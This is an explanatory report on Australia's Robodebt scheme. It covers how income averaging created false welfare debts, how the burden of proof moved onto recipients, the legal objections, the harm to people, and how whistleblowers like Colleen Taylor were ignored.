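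So the method could err in either direction, and Glenn confirmed that averaging left some people better off and overstated the debts of others. There is little reason to think the errors cancelled out. People claim benefits when their earnings drop, so averaging over a whole year tends to move income into the fortnights when they were on benefit. Data matching also selected people whose employers had reported more income than they had declared to Centrelink, as happens when someone works before or after a period on benefit. Even if the errors had cancelled out overall, the debts DHS missed would not have helped the people who received false ones.

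The DHS guidelines also noted that if someone who reported every fortnight had under-declared, an annual figure might give no evidence that the report for any given fortnight was false. An average could suggest that something was wrong during the year, but it could not show which fortnightly reports were false.

### How much recipients' incomes varied

The Royal Commission asked Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, whether officials could reasonably have assumed that recipients earned much the same each fortnight. For his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), he examined DSS records from 2010–11 to 2018–19, and he described his findings in a summary republished by Austaxpolicy. The records covered five payments, which accounted for about 91 per cent of the people DHS reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

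Between 20 and 40 per cent of people on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, or Youth Allowance had earnings while receiving the payment. These two groups made up three-quarters of the people Robodebt affected. Very few recipients with income had a stable income over a financial year:

- less than 3 per cent of those on youth payments
- around 5 per cent of those on Newstart or Austudy, a payment for older students
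- 5 to 10 per cent of those on parenting payments.

More than 90 per cent of the others had periods when their income differed from their own average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed by over A$200. At the 50-cent rate in the examples above, an error of A$200 in someone's income can change that fortnight's payment by A$100.

Many people were also on benefit for only part of the year. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart when the 2015–16 financial year began, and during the year about 500,000 entered and 325,000 left. Nearly 1.2 million people received it at some point, fewer than the sum of the first two figures, presumably because some people entered more than once. Anyone who joined or left partway through the year had fortnights off benefit, and averaging could count wages earned in those fortnights as income received while on benefit.

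Whiteford's data show that very few people had earnings steady enough to make averaging safe without further checks. DHS could have learned this from records that DSS held. Because the data cover incomes rather than debts, they cannot show how many debts were false. For someone whose pay moved between A$300 and A$500, averaging would have given a wrong figure in nearly every fortnight, but the total might still have been roughly right.

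Governments had also encouraged irregular earnings. Whiteford writes that since 1980 Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times to get recipients into part-time and casual work. The resulting schemes included the Working Credit and the more generous Income Bank for students, which let people who earned little in some fortnights keep more of what they earned in others. Whiteford thought the conflict between averaging and these policies should have been obvious from the start. He had warned about averaging in 2017, and in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

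### Students, casual workers and people between jobs

Students were especially vulnerable to false debts because the Australian academic year starts early in the calendar year, halfway through the tax year. Deanna Amato, whose court case ended the use of averaging, told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the tax year and then stopped in order to study. She claimed Austudy only in the second half of the year, but DHS averaged her wages over all twelve months. Her case follows the same pattern as the simplified example of the woman with the A$4,550 debt.

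Casual workers' pay could change from one fortnight to the next even within a single job. Whiteford cites official statistics from 2014 showing that nearly 40 per cent of casual workers did not work the same hours each week and around 53 per cent had pay that varied between pay periods. Those shares had been broadly stable since 2008.

Mr S, a casual security guard who complained to Glenn, said he had claimed Newstart only when he had no work. In October 2016 he went online and confirmed the ATO's income figure, which was the correct total for the year. DHS spread it over his whole period of employment and told him he owed A$3,777.43. After he updated his income details, DHS reduced the debt to zero in January 2017.

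Seasonal workers can earn most of a year's wages in a few months and claim benefits in the rest, so a yearly average creates false debts for them, as it did for Amato. The same could happen to anyone who found a job soon after claiming. A woman Glenn calls Ms B received Newstart for six weeks in 2010–11, after returning from overseas, and then started full-time work. DHS sent its letters to her parents' address, where she no longer lived. When she did not reply, it applied the ATO data and raised a debt of A$1,441.64. A compliance officer later recalculated the debt as A$267.51.

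Ms B did owe something, and irregular work also made real overpayments more likely. Barnold Law (2022) reprints part of a Senate committee report in which a youth care worker on day, afternoon and night shifts said it was impossible to report earnings accurately. DHS had reason to investigate such cases. But averaging was a poor way to correct these workers' mistakes, because an average is least reliable for people with changing shifts.

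### How many debts were wrong?

Nobody knows, although several published figures look like an answer.

The 76 per cent figure that Holmes quotes in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* is probably the share of people with debts who had a debt for which DHS used averaging. She gives it as a share of those "subject to the OCI", which could also mean everyone who had received a letter. But if 99,404 people are 76 per cent, the whole group is about 131,000, which is close to the 126,571 people who received OCI debt notices in 2016, and to the more than 133,000 debts that SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected* reports for the second half of that year. Some of the averaged debts will have been correct, or close to it.

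In early 2017, the most quoted figure was that 20 per cent of people had no debt once they had explained the discrepancy. Glenn rightly objected to calling this an error rate, because DHS had not yet raised debts against these people. Martin (2017), in *Centrelink debacle much worse than thought*, put the true rate of mistakes much higher, perhaps at 90 per cent. If a mistake means a wrong income figure in at least one fortnight, Whiteford's later data make 90 per cent plausible for averaged debts. If it means a debt that should have been zero, the published figures neither support nor rule out 90 per cent.

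Reassessments are firmer evidence. HuffPost Australia's *Centrelink sent out 20,000 false robodebts in just a few months* reports a written answer from the minister, Alan Tudge. By 31 March 2017, DHS had reduced 7,456 OCI debts to zero and lowered another 12,524. The total, 19,980, is equal to about 15 per cent of the number of people with OCI debts in late January, which was roughly 131,000.

The headline overstates this a little, as do two Labor politicians in the article who called all 20,000 people innocent. By the department's revised figures, 12,524 of them still owed something. But 15 per cent is likely to be much too low an estimate of the share of debts that were wrong. DHS generally corrected a debt only after the person provided better information, and many people had had only a few months to do so. The count also doesn't separate averaging from other faults, such as wages the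 program had counted twice.

Ms B's debt fell by 81 per cent when it was corrected. Another complainant, Ms G, had a debt of A$2,914.20 that fell by 79 per cent once she supplied payslips. Both had complained to the Ombudsman, so their cases cannot be treated as typical. Glenn suggested that DHS test a sizeable sample of OCI debts, including those of people who had never responded to the first letter. Without such a test, DHS could not say how often it was wrong about the people who hadn't responded.

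The department had trouble identifying which debts it had averaged. After it stopped the practice in November 2019, Stuart Robert, then the minister responsible, maintained that the change would affect only a "small cohort" of the 734,000 debts raised since the online program began. Officials told a Senate committee that they had no data set of averaged debts and would have to check every debt, according to The Canberra Times' *Hundreds of staff on robodebt clean up but few answers*. Yet nearly three years earlier, the Department of Human Services (DHS) had produced a count of averaged debts for the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI).

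The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program* describes the 470,000 debts that the government gave up in May 2020 as based wholly or partly on averaging. That is 64 per cent of 734,000, so on these figures what Robert called a small cohort was a majority, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same period.

The refunds removed the main reason to work out what each person had owed. Services Australia's *Information about Robodebt* defines a robodebt by its method, as a debt that used averaged ATO income between July 2015 and November 2019. Because averages alone could not lawfully establish a debt, the government gave up all of these debts, including those of people who had been overpaid. The Parliament of Australia document that argued for a Royal Commission estimates that the program raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts.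 That is the amount DHS claimed, and it is unknown how much of it people did not owe. Holmes added that nobody knows how many of the debts DHS recovered proved smaller than the cost of recovering them once people produced payslips.

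## How did recipients come to carry the burden of proof?

DHS shifted the burden of proof to recipients when it stopped asking employers for missing payroll records and averaged the annual income figure instead. Recipients, often without knowing it, then had both the work of finding evidence and the risk of losing if nobody found any.

### From first letter to debt collector

In 2013 a woman Glenn calls Ms C was studying and working casually for several employers while receiving Austudy and Newstart. Her pay varied, and she said she had reported it as required. On 14 October 2016 she received a letter about a discrepancy. She logged in to OCI and agreed with the totals shown, but could not work out how to correct the fortnightly amounts. The program calculated a debt of A$4,386.09.

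DHS asked her for payslips. One of her employers had closed and another had archived its records. She requested a reassessment on 2 November and later supplied payslips and other evidence. On 9 December, before the reassessment was finished, a debt collection agency demanded immediate payment of the whole sum. She eventually agreed to pay a lump sum of A$500 and then A$80 a week.

On 12 December a compliance officer mistakenly marked her case as completed, which produced a letter giving her debt as A$0. When she checked at a Centrelink office, staff told her the letter was wrong and she still owed money. DHS finished the manual reassessment on 17 January 2017 and reduced the debt to A$507.55, less than an eighth of what the collector had demanded. The A$500 lump sum alone would have covered nearly all of the reduced debt.

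### Letters that never reached people

Ms C saw her letter in time, but some former recipients had left the benefit system years earlier and had little reason to keep their postal address up to date or check their myGov account.

A man Glenn calls Mr R had not moved since 2011–12, the year in question, but DHS had sent its letters to his online account. DHS said it had also sent him text messages, which he could not recall. He found the letters on 2 January 2017, after seeing news reports about the program, but the deadline had passed. Eight days later he gave his earnings over the phone, and he turned out to owe nothing.

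Ms G, whose debt later fell by 79 per cent, had set up her myGov account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. She learned of the debt a few days before giving birth, and her baby then needed hospital care. She emailed DHS on 14 November 2016 to ask for an explanation. An officer tried once to reach her but failed. On 2 December DHS's system automatically referred the debt to a collection agency because she had not arranged to pay.

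More than 6,500 of the first letters went to wrong addresses, according to a 2017 news report preserved by News Sniffer. That is about 3 per cent of the 217,403 letters DHS sent between July and December 2016, a figure given to the Senate and reported by the Tasmanian Times. The share of people who missed their letters was probably much higher, because DHS could not count letters that new tenants threw away, and messages left unread in online accounts did not count as wrongly addressed.

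### What DHS left out of the letters

The staff who designed OCI deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the first letter. Holmes found that they wanted to force recipients to respond online and had drawn on "behavioural insights", the study of how wording and design affect what people do. Many recipients rang Centrelink's general lines instead, where they waited longer for staff who often knew little about OCI.

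The Ombudsman's office recommended on 6 January 2017 that DHS include the number. Two weeks later, DHS printed it in bold, halfway down the first page. DHS then moved it to the back page, in ordinary type, in the redesigned February letter, and Glenn recommended returning it to the front.

The wording misled people more seriously. DHS asked recipients to "confirm" their employment income and attached the ATO's figure, which was often the correct total for the year. Someone who recognised the total had good reason to confirm it. DHS did not tell them that it would divide the total across fortnights, that this could create a debt, or that they could ask for more time or an officer's help. It said it would "update" their details with the ATO's information if they did nothing, which did not suggest that they could receive a bill for thousands of dollars.

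The debt notice included phone numbers but no calculation. DHS told people to go online for the details. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, nobody could understand how DHS had calculated the debts.

Even DHS staff had difficulty explaining the debts. A man Glenn calls Mr J rang about a possible overpayment on 5 December 2016. In a call that lasted more than 47 minutes, a staff member told him there seemed to be an error and he didn't need to do anything. Two days later he received a demand for A$92.28. DHS removed the debt after he gave his earnings over the phone, but refused him compensation because he had suffered no financial loss. In that decision, it conceded that several of its officers had been unable to explain how the debt arose.

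### Evidence from years ago

OCI covered income from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so in late 2016 some recipients had to account for wages they had earned more than six years before. DHS's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and the ATO required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for two years. DHS later advised people to keep their employment records indefinitely, but this came too late for those who had followed the old advice and discarded their payslips.

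Former employers were often no help either. Some had closed, changed payroll systems or paid in cash, and others refused to cooperate. Glenn mentions people who had worked for a partner or relative, where the relationship had since broken down or involved violence. Holmes adds that some recipients were embarrassed to tell an old employer that they had been on benefits.

People without payslips could sometimes use bank statements instead, but they might have to pay their bank for copies. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* cites evidence to the inquiry that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements.

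In 2016 Parliament made old debts easier to pursue by repealing a six-year limit on starting court proceedings to recover social security debts. In the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's list of recommendations, Holmes called for the limit to be restored so that welfare recipients would be in the same position as other debtors.

### How silence became evidence

DHS knew before it launched OCI that most people might not reply. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and half of those accepted the ATO's data. At those rates, the rule for people who did not reply would apply to most cases, and about 80 per cent of all cases would rest on the employer's annual figure.

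Holmes found the pilot results "alarming", according to extracts from her report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. She wrote that if the full program went the same way, 60 per cent of the interventions would involve debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. That figure may be slightly high for people who did not respond, since an average does not always produce a debt. But it leaves out people who confirmed the annual total without knowing what DHS would do with it.

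DHS treated everyone who didn't respond to its letters alike, although silence is poor evidence that someone owes money. Some people may have known they were overpaid and ignored the letter, but others may not have received it, may not have understood it, or may have thought their dealings with Centrelink had ended years ago.

Many people who understood the demand still gave in. In 2019, community lawyers and financial counsellors told a Senate inquiry that people with low literacy often accepted debts they believed were wrong because they felt powerless to challenge them, The Canberra Times reported. DHS would have counted these people as having agreed.

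### Collecting the money

Once DHS had issued a debt notice, current recipients had 28 days to agree on repayments. After that, DHS automatically withheld part of their benefit. It expected former recipients to enter a repayment arrangement and sent their debts to private collectors if they did not. Some people first learned that they had a debt when a collector contacted them, according to the Australian Senate's summary of the program.

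DHS could also issue a garnishee notice, an order requiring someone who holds or owes a debtor's money to pay it to the government. It sent these notices to banks and to the ATO, which handed over tax refunds. The power also covered wages and compensation payments. Holmes found that the department's systems generated the vast majority of these notices automatically. A computer could therefore select a person, calculate the debt and take their tax refund without an employer or a DHS officer confirming the income figure.

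The government could also issue orders stopping debtors from leaving Australia. Several people told the Royal Commission how the threat of such an order had affected their wellbeing and their response to the debt.

Asking for a review did not reliably stop collection. DHS gave Ms B more time to find documents, but a collection agency kept asking her to pay. In February 2017 DHS told Glenn that it would pause recovery during internal reviews and was taking debts back from collectors until it was satisfied that people knew about their debts. Even so, Holmes recommended in 2023 that people get a proper chance to challenge a debt before anyone tries to recover it.

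### What the law required

Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, had heard welfare appeals as a member of the AAT. In *The New Digital Future for Welfare* (2018), he argued that the department had no power to move the burden of proof to recipients. He started from *McDonald*, a 1984 case in which an appeal bench of the Federal Court held that neither side carries a formal burden of proof in social security matters. The official must instead be satisfied, on the evidence, of whatever the statute requires.

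When the evidence leaves an official unsure, the outcome depends on the decision the statute asks for. An official must be satisfied that a pension should be cancelled before cancelling it, and that a new applicant qualifies before granting a payment. If the official is unsure, an existing pension therefore continues and a new applicant gets nothing. A social security debt exists only where legislation creates one, so an official who is unsure whether a person was overpaid has to conclude that there is no debt. DHS reversed this under OCI, where uncertainty led to a debt.

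Carney then argued that an average could not remove the uncertainty, because for someone with irregular work the same annual total is compatible with almost any debt from zero to the amount claimed. He also relied on *Briginshaw*, a 1938 case in which the High Court held that serious allegations need stronger evidence than "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". He considered an alleged welfare debt serious enough to qualify because it carries stigma and might affect a person's credit or admission to a profession.

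*McDonald* also contains the best legal argument for the government. Justice Woodward accepted that a decision-maker may draw an unfavourable conclusion when a party produces no evidence of facts that only that party knows. But employers also knew what recipients had earned, and DHS could demand the payroll records. And a failure to answer a letter proves little if the letter may not have arrived.

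Even when a recipient conceded a point, officials had to make their own findings, under a 1991 Federal Court decision that Carney cites. In any case, people who clicked to confirm an annual total had conceded nothing about their fortnightly income.

In a shorter article for the lawyers' magazine LSJ, Carney wrote that *McDonald* placed the onus of proof on Centrelink. His longer account is more accurate, because the judges rejected formal burdens of proof altogether, but for debts the practical result is the same. He also wrongly called OCI a machine-learning system, but the legal argument does not depend on this. In November 2019 the Federal Court's orders in Amato's case confirmed his central point about averages.

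### Letters without legal force, and the penalty

The Robodebt letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", so recipients could easily believe that they had a legal duty to reply. The letters imposed no such duty and were not the legal notices that officers had once sent. Holmes found no sign that anyone had considered the department's legal basis for asking.

The 10 per cent penalty, which applied to people who withheld or misreported income without a reasonable excuse, had an even weaker basis. Later internal legal advice seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income, which Holmes called "an extraordinary assumption". DHS was inferring misconduct from an unreliable calculation and then charging people for it.

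To decide whether a person had an excuse, OCI asked whether any "personal factors" had affected their ability to declare income correctly. It asked this before the person knew there was a debt, so someone who believed they had declared everything would naturally answer no. The program added the penalty if the person answered no or didn't answer. Glenn pointed out that the real cause might be a DHS employee who had failed to enter income the recipient had declared. An officer reading the file could have noticed such an error.

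In its first letters, in July 2016, DHS warned recipients about the penalty but did not mention the exception for a reasonable excuse. It added the exception in August. After Glenn's office raised concerns, DHS stopped adding the penalty automatically for people who responded and reported personal factors. Glenn gives conflicting accounts of whether it also stopped doing so for people who did not respond.

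### The government's defence

Ministers and officials argued that recipients had a chance to correct the data. In 2018 officials told the Ombudsman's office that averaging used the best available evidence, and that DHS resorted to averaging only when a customer had not taken the opportunity to provide information.

DHS was entitled to ask recipients to explain discrepancies. Glenn thought this entirely reasonable, and Carney agreed that asking the recipient first was quicker and cheaper than going to the employer. DHS would also reassess a debt whenever new evidence came in. But it averaged wages even for some people who had responded, including Mr S and Ms D, who had both answered its questions online. And an average was the best available evidence only because DHS had stopped asking employers for better evidence.

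The government's other defence, quoted in an article by Carney for Austaxpolicy, was that Robodebt did not "change how income was assessed or how debts were calculated". The arithmetic was old, but DHS had changed when it used that arithmetic and who had to find the evidence. Carney's reply was generous to the department. He assumed that someone at Centrelink still endorsed each result, or at least should, but OCI did not require anyone to do so.

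A Senate committee rejected the government's position in June 2017. It wrote that the onus of proving a debt "must remain with the department" and recommended that DHS again take full responsibility for calculating debts, using actual fortnightly earnings. Carney commented that the law already required this. The committee found "a fundamental lack of procedural fairness" at every stage and called the system "so flawed that it was set up to fail", according to a news report preserved by News Sniffer.

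In its report, published by the Parliament of Australia, the committee noted that many people did not know their rights. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, the senators also described a power imbalance that left many recipients too overwhelmed to challenge a debt. They recommended suspending the program until DHS had fixed it. Christian Porter, the Minister for Social Services, refused to apologise, and the program continued.

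In November 2019, the same week as the Federal Court's orders, Stuart Robert, by then the responsible minister, still maintained that there was "no change" to the onus of proof. InDaily's *Robo-debt should be legally dead* (2019) reports that he described the new requirement for more evidence as a refinement, and spoke of continuing to use averages to prompt recipients to contact the department. It was lawful to use an average as a reason to open an enquiry, but Robodebt had used averages to end enquiries.

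### Effects on recipients

Most of the evidence about how Robodebt affected people comes from their own testimony. Per Capita (2023), an Australian think tank, noted that there was little empirical research on the program's impact. The testimony is consistent about the kinds of harm people suffered, but it cannot show how common each kind was.

People took out loans, sold their cars or spent their savings to pay the debts, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*, and some said they felt ashamed at being accused. In the Senate report that Barnold Law reprints, one recipient said staff had wrongly told them by phone that their circumstances had changed, and asked, "How do you fight that?" Witnesses at the 2019 Senate inquiry thought that letters asking people to prove they had no debt caused as much anxiety as the debts did.

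Ms C emailed the minister on 4 January 2017. She wrote that she had missed shifts while spending hours on the phone to Centrelink, that she had lost her job because of the stress, and that she had been having suicidal thoughts. DHS apparently did not treat the email as a complaint. Nearly three weeks later, an officer who had seen it referred her to a social worker, but she declined the assessment. DHS had procedures for helping vulnerable recipients, but it relied largely on existing markers in their records to identify them. Glenn warned that the debt process itself could make a person vulnerable.

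The Royal Commission also heard about people who had died by suicide. One was Rhys Cauzzo, a young man in Melbourne who died on 26 January 2017, about ten weeks after a collection company began pursuing him for A$17,000. The company had sent him six letters and called him 13 times, according to the commission's findings (The New Daily, 2023). The government later reduced the debt to zero.

Holmes wrote that the commission knew of "a number of people" with alleged debts who had died by suicide, which leaves the cause open. But elsewhere, as quoted by AAP, she held the program responsible for the harm to relatives of people who took their own lives "because of the despair the scheme caused them". According to a BBC report carried by RNZ (2023), the inquiry found at least three known suicides as a result of Robodebt. Nobody has established a total. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a death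 after a debt notice does not show that the notice caused it.

Holmes accepted that each death may have led to an internal review of that person's case. None of them led DHS or DSS to review how the program was raising debts.

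## What happened when staff reported the errors?

Some compliance officers said they had objected to Robodebt from the 2015 pilots onwards because they could see it producing debts that people did not owe. Managers usually replied that the policy allowed it and that recipients could correct the figures. Officers fixed many individual debts, but DHS kept averaging income. Colleen Taylor's objections are the best documented. She raised them with her supervisor, then the help desk, then her directors and finally the head of the department.

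### Colleen Taylor's first warnings

Taylor joined the public service in 1984 and became a Centrelink compliance officer in Queensland. In 7am's *The woman who exposed Robodebt* (2025), a podcast episode first released in 2023, she says her team used to look at what Centrelink had told a recipient as well as what the person had earned, and sometimes waived a debt because the department's own procedures had caused the mistake. In 2015 a senior manager visited Brisbane and told staff that they would now raise debts by averaging PAYG data. Staff wondered how that could work, since they had always tried to avoid averaging.

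She was most troubled by an instruction about evidence that DHS already had. In the manual program, where officers processed the first Robodebt cases by hand, she could find documents on a recipient's file proving that there was no debt. She said officers could not use them if the recipient had supplied them a couple of years earlier. Checking the record sometimes took 30 seconds. She argued that skipping the check didn't even save work, because the recipient would then call to ask for a review and an officer would have to go through the case anyway.

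In early 2016 Taylor wrote to her supervisor and to the department's internal Compliance Help Desk. According to *Colleen Taylor* (Coade, 2024), a profile for a public service news site, the help desk answered that recipients could explain why a notice was wrong, and knew that DHS would otherwise rely on the matched data. This was correct as a statement of policy. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records that internal policy advice of April 2015 had supported the program on much the same condition. But the answer did not address Taylor's question, which was about evidence in the department's own files.

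She then went to her director and assistant director. In an email quoted in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), she wrote, "We are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists," and called this "a fraudulent act". She also warned that many people could not challenge their debts because DHS was sending letters to their old addresses. She argued that the department's plan for detecting fraud by its employees should protect recipients too. The assistant director rebuked her, according to 7am.

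Taylor objected to more than averaging. She told Coade that DHS should never have raised debts from raw PAYG data, because a person had to interpret the gross income, the dates and the employer's name. Holmes later took a similar view of the employer's income figure.

### The email to the secretary

On 25 January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, sent all staff a message about what she considered misrepresentations in the media. She assured them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated and recovered debts. The 2015 Cabinet proposal had contained almost the same assurance. Holmes found that Campbell's statement was false and did not address the criticism.

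Taylor assumed that a secretary would not know the procedures in detail and that somebody must be deceiving her. Taylor wrote her reply at home. Her team leader told her to shorten it because nobody would read that much, but she burst into tears and refused to change a word. The email's subject line began "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary", according to the exhibit list on the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2, 13 December 2022* (2022).

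She told Campbell "You are being misled" in an email that The Canberra Times dates to February. She described "a very dramatic change" over the previous 18 months in how compliance staff assessed income and calculated debts. Shorten's *Don't feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme* quotes a blunter line: "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers".

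Campbell rang Taylor briefly to say that two of her staff would take the matter up, and Taylor told her colleagues that management was listening. The next day Taylor spent about two hours on the phone with the two officials. She did not yet know that averaging lacked a legal basis, so she assumed DHS was stuck with it and focused on the harm it was doing. At the end, she recalled, one official summed up her argument as being that the old process was laborious and the new one would be much quicker. Taylor told her team leader that she didn't think the official had "listened to a word I said".

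The emails were exhibits at the Royal Commission, but this description of the phone meeting comes from Taylor's memory. The Canberra Times also reports that officials assured her they were considering her suggestions. Holmes found that Campbell had failed to engage with the concerns of Taylor and another whistleblower.

### Retirement, testimony and an honour

In early 2017 Taylor was reviewing debts in which the software had counted one employer as two. She told her team leaders that people would kill themselves if DHS kept doing this. One of them agreed but said "it's just gone too far". Weeks later, she read about the death of Rhys Cauzzo and told her manager that it was starting to happen.

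Taylor went on leave that May and retired in July, earlier than she had planned. She received no letter of thanks after 32 years. DHS wrote to remind her that disclosing confidential information could lead to up to two years in prison. Coade reports that colleagues who retired at about the same time did not get one of these reminders. Taylor took the letter as an attempt to silence her, and said it had worked.

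When the Royal Commission opened in 2022, she sent it an anonymous submission. A journalist then told her that her emails were already on the commission's website, with her name on them. She testified in Brisbane on 13 December, taking off her glasses so that she could not see the people in the room. She had worked under both procedures and could describe what had changed. She told the commission that before Robodebt, officers had very rarely averaged income across a whole PAYG period because the result would be inaccurate, and that many recipients had explained to her that they had not worked for the full year.

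In June 2024 Taylor received a Medal of the Order of Australia for service to public administration. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt hero awarded King's Birthday honour* repeats Holmes's comment that witnesses like Taylor had "restored faith" in the public service, and that it was a shame nobody had listened to people of her calibre. Taylor told Coade that being honoured for telling the truth showed how bad things had been, and that she still lay awake wondering what she should have explained better.

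### What other staff reported

The staff who came forward described strikingly similar replies from their managers, though Holmes did not assume that every employee had the same experience.

Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, wrote in The Guardian that she had objected while working on one of the first pilots. She says that she and others were told to "resign, transfer or comply". In January 2023 she told the Royal Commission that managers had instructed staff to get the job done with "no care on accuracy, no care on correctness". She has since sued the Commonwealth. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports her claim that a team leader gave her the same three options in mid-2016, after she had said it was wrong to average casual workers' pay. The Commonwealth denies receiving her concerns about the program's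 lawfulness.

*More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) includes several anonymous submissions to the commission. A former service centre employee wrote that staff had raised averaging at meetings with their manager and team leaders, who threatened them when they wanted to take it higher and told them to "shut up and just do our job". Another said that a colleague had called the idea illegal at an early meeting and was not invited to later ones. A third, who had worked at Centrelink from 2003 to 2020, claimed that they had complained to the national manager and the secretary, made a formal internal disclosure, and then been bullied and dismissed.

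Taren Preston, a Centrelink social worker, testified that when she reported recipients' distress, senior officers would say "So sad, too bad", according to The Canberra Times.

Nobody has tested the anonymous claims in public, and most of these people spoke after the government had abandoned the scheme, so they may remember opposing it more than they did. But Taylor's emails date from 2016 and 2017, and at least one employee complained to the press while Robodebt was running. She said in the Blue Mountains Gazette's *They don't care about average Australians* that management wanted the savings and "weren't interested in hearing what we thought about it". She also said senior officials believed they could open an unfinished online system to the public and fix it later, which fits the way DHS released OCI.

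The Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU), which represents Centrelink staff, began hearing serious concerns from its members in early 2017. It issued media releases and open letters and wrote formally to ministers and DHS executives, but Holmes found that it received little meaningful response. In 2023 the union's national secretary, Melissa Donnelly, told The Canberra Times that every frontline worker she had spoken to thought it was obvious from the first day that the system would not work.

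### Who could see, correct or change what

A worker can stop a false debt only if they can see that it is false and have the authority to correct it. To prevent similar debts, they also need a way to get the rule changed. Staff at different points in Robodebt lacked different ones of these three things.

| Who | Could they see the error? | Could they correct the debt? | Could they get the rule changed? |
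|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the manual program, 2015–16 | Yes, if they opened the file | Only with evidence DHS allowed them to use | No. Managers restated the policy |
| Staff under OCI, when a recipient never replied | No. Nobody had to look | No | No |
| Officers reassessing a debt | Yes, once the recipient sent evidence | Yes | No |
| Temporary staff, from 2017 | Less easily, without experience of the old checks | In the cases assigned to them | No |
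| Senior managers | Yes, from internal analysis, the pilots and staff emails | Yes | Yes |

Taylor could see the error in 2016, but she needed permission to act on it. Requiring staff to check the file would therefore not have been enough to help the recipients in her cases. OCI then removed that check as well.

Officers who reassessed debts had the most power over a single case, but correcting one debt would not help the next person with the same kind of debt. The specialist who used Ms D's payslips to correct her debt did what a compliance officer would have done before 2015. An anonymous submission in Johnson describes staff reducing a debt of about A$10,000 to zero in around 55 minutes, while the woman who supposedly owed it stayed on the phone and said she would take her own life. If that account is right, either staff could already get the evidence to clear her or DHS dropped the claim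 to end a crisis.

Officers corrected thousands of OCI debts. Each correction was a sign that the method was flawed, but DHS treated it as a normal part of the process, in which recipients supplied better information. A worker could therefore correct many false debts without management counting any of the corrections as a complaint about averaging.

Senior managers are the exception in the table, because they had all three. The Attorney-General's Department summary cites a DHS analysis from 2014, before the scheme began, in which just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. The summary does not give the sizes of the differences, which may have been small. Even so, more than a year before Taylor wrote her first email, DHS had found that the two methods rarely agreed.

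The rule was also easier to suspend than managers' replies to staff implied. The Canberra Times reports that Tenille Collins, a former DHS director, told the commission she had authorised staff to switch off the process that automatically issued debts to people who had not replied. She also testified that Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary, had repeatedly threatened her job and told her she "was not a very good public servant". Golightly has since died.

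### Why the warnings did not travel upward

DHS did not properly consult frontline employees before the scheme began, and by the time they saw it, the forecast savings were already in the Budget. The compliance branch had been under pressure since 2014 to handle more cases. Holmes concluded that the focus on savings and numbers meant stopping was "never an option". A team leader who agreed with Taylor could sympathise, but pausing would have put those numbers at risk.

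This also shaped how managers interpreted objections. When an officer said that a debt was false, someone could have checked the claim against the file, but the help desk replied as though she had misunderstood the policy. Campbell responded to the press coverage in the same way in January 2017, telling staff that nothing had changed. Once managers regarded the criticism as a misunderstanding, the remedy seemed to be more explanation, and more examples from staff could make little difference.

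Senior officials also had trouble passing bad news to each other. After the 2015 pilots, staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but an email of 25 November 2015 reported that Mark Withnell, the general manager, had said it was not going to her. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, Holmes saw two possible explanations: Campbell had heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff were afraid to deliver them. Scott Britton, one of the managers who developed the scheme, had described that fear in his evidence.

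Andrew Podger, who was public service commissioner from 2002 to 2004 and wrote a report for the Royal Commission, blames the insecurity of department heads. They once held permanent posts but now serve five-year terms, so they cannot be sure how ministers will take unwelcome advice. He told The Canberra Times that this led other senior officials to stay silent. His account is plausible for senior officials in Canberra, but it explains less about a service centre where, according to the submissions, team leaders threatened clerks for asking to speak to someone more senior.

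Some staff kept quiet because they feared reprisal, and others were exhausted. In an anonymous submission, one worker described drinking at lunch, calling in sick and no longer questioning decisions that were plainly wrong. Another left because the job meant harming people. Staff told the commission they had heard suicide attempts over the phone, and some said their training had not prepared them to handle such calls or to advise people correctly about their rights. When experienced officers gave up or left, the department lost some of its knowledge of how the checks used to work.

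The replacements were less likely to have that knowledge. In 2018 DHS began using labour-hire workers, who are employed by an outside agency, to answer calls and handle reviews. Community Legal Centres Australia says that these short-term staff lacked the expertise the work required. Taylor believed that managers had brought in new people to push out those who understood what was going on. Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell as secretary in September 2017, said that the online system was meant to handle nearly all the reviews but had not, that recipients needed someone to talk to, and that the government did not want to add permanent public servants. Her account fits the long phone queues of early 2017. Even if managers did not intend to remove experienced staff, the effect on warnings may have been much the same, because workers who had never requested payroll records from an employer would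 find it harder to notice that nobody was requesting them.

Taylor kept her complaints inside the department out of loyalty, and later said she was ashamed of that. As a result, everyone who judged her evidence while she worked there belonged to the organisation that had promised the savings. The warning letter she received when she retired shows the consequences she might have faced if she had complained outside the department.

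### Recommendations 13.1 and 13.2

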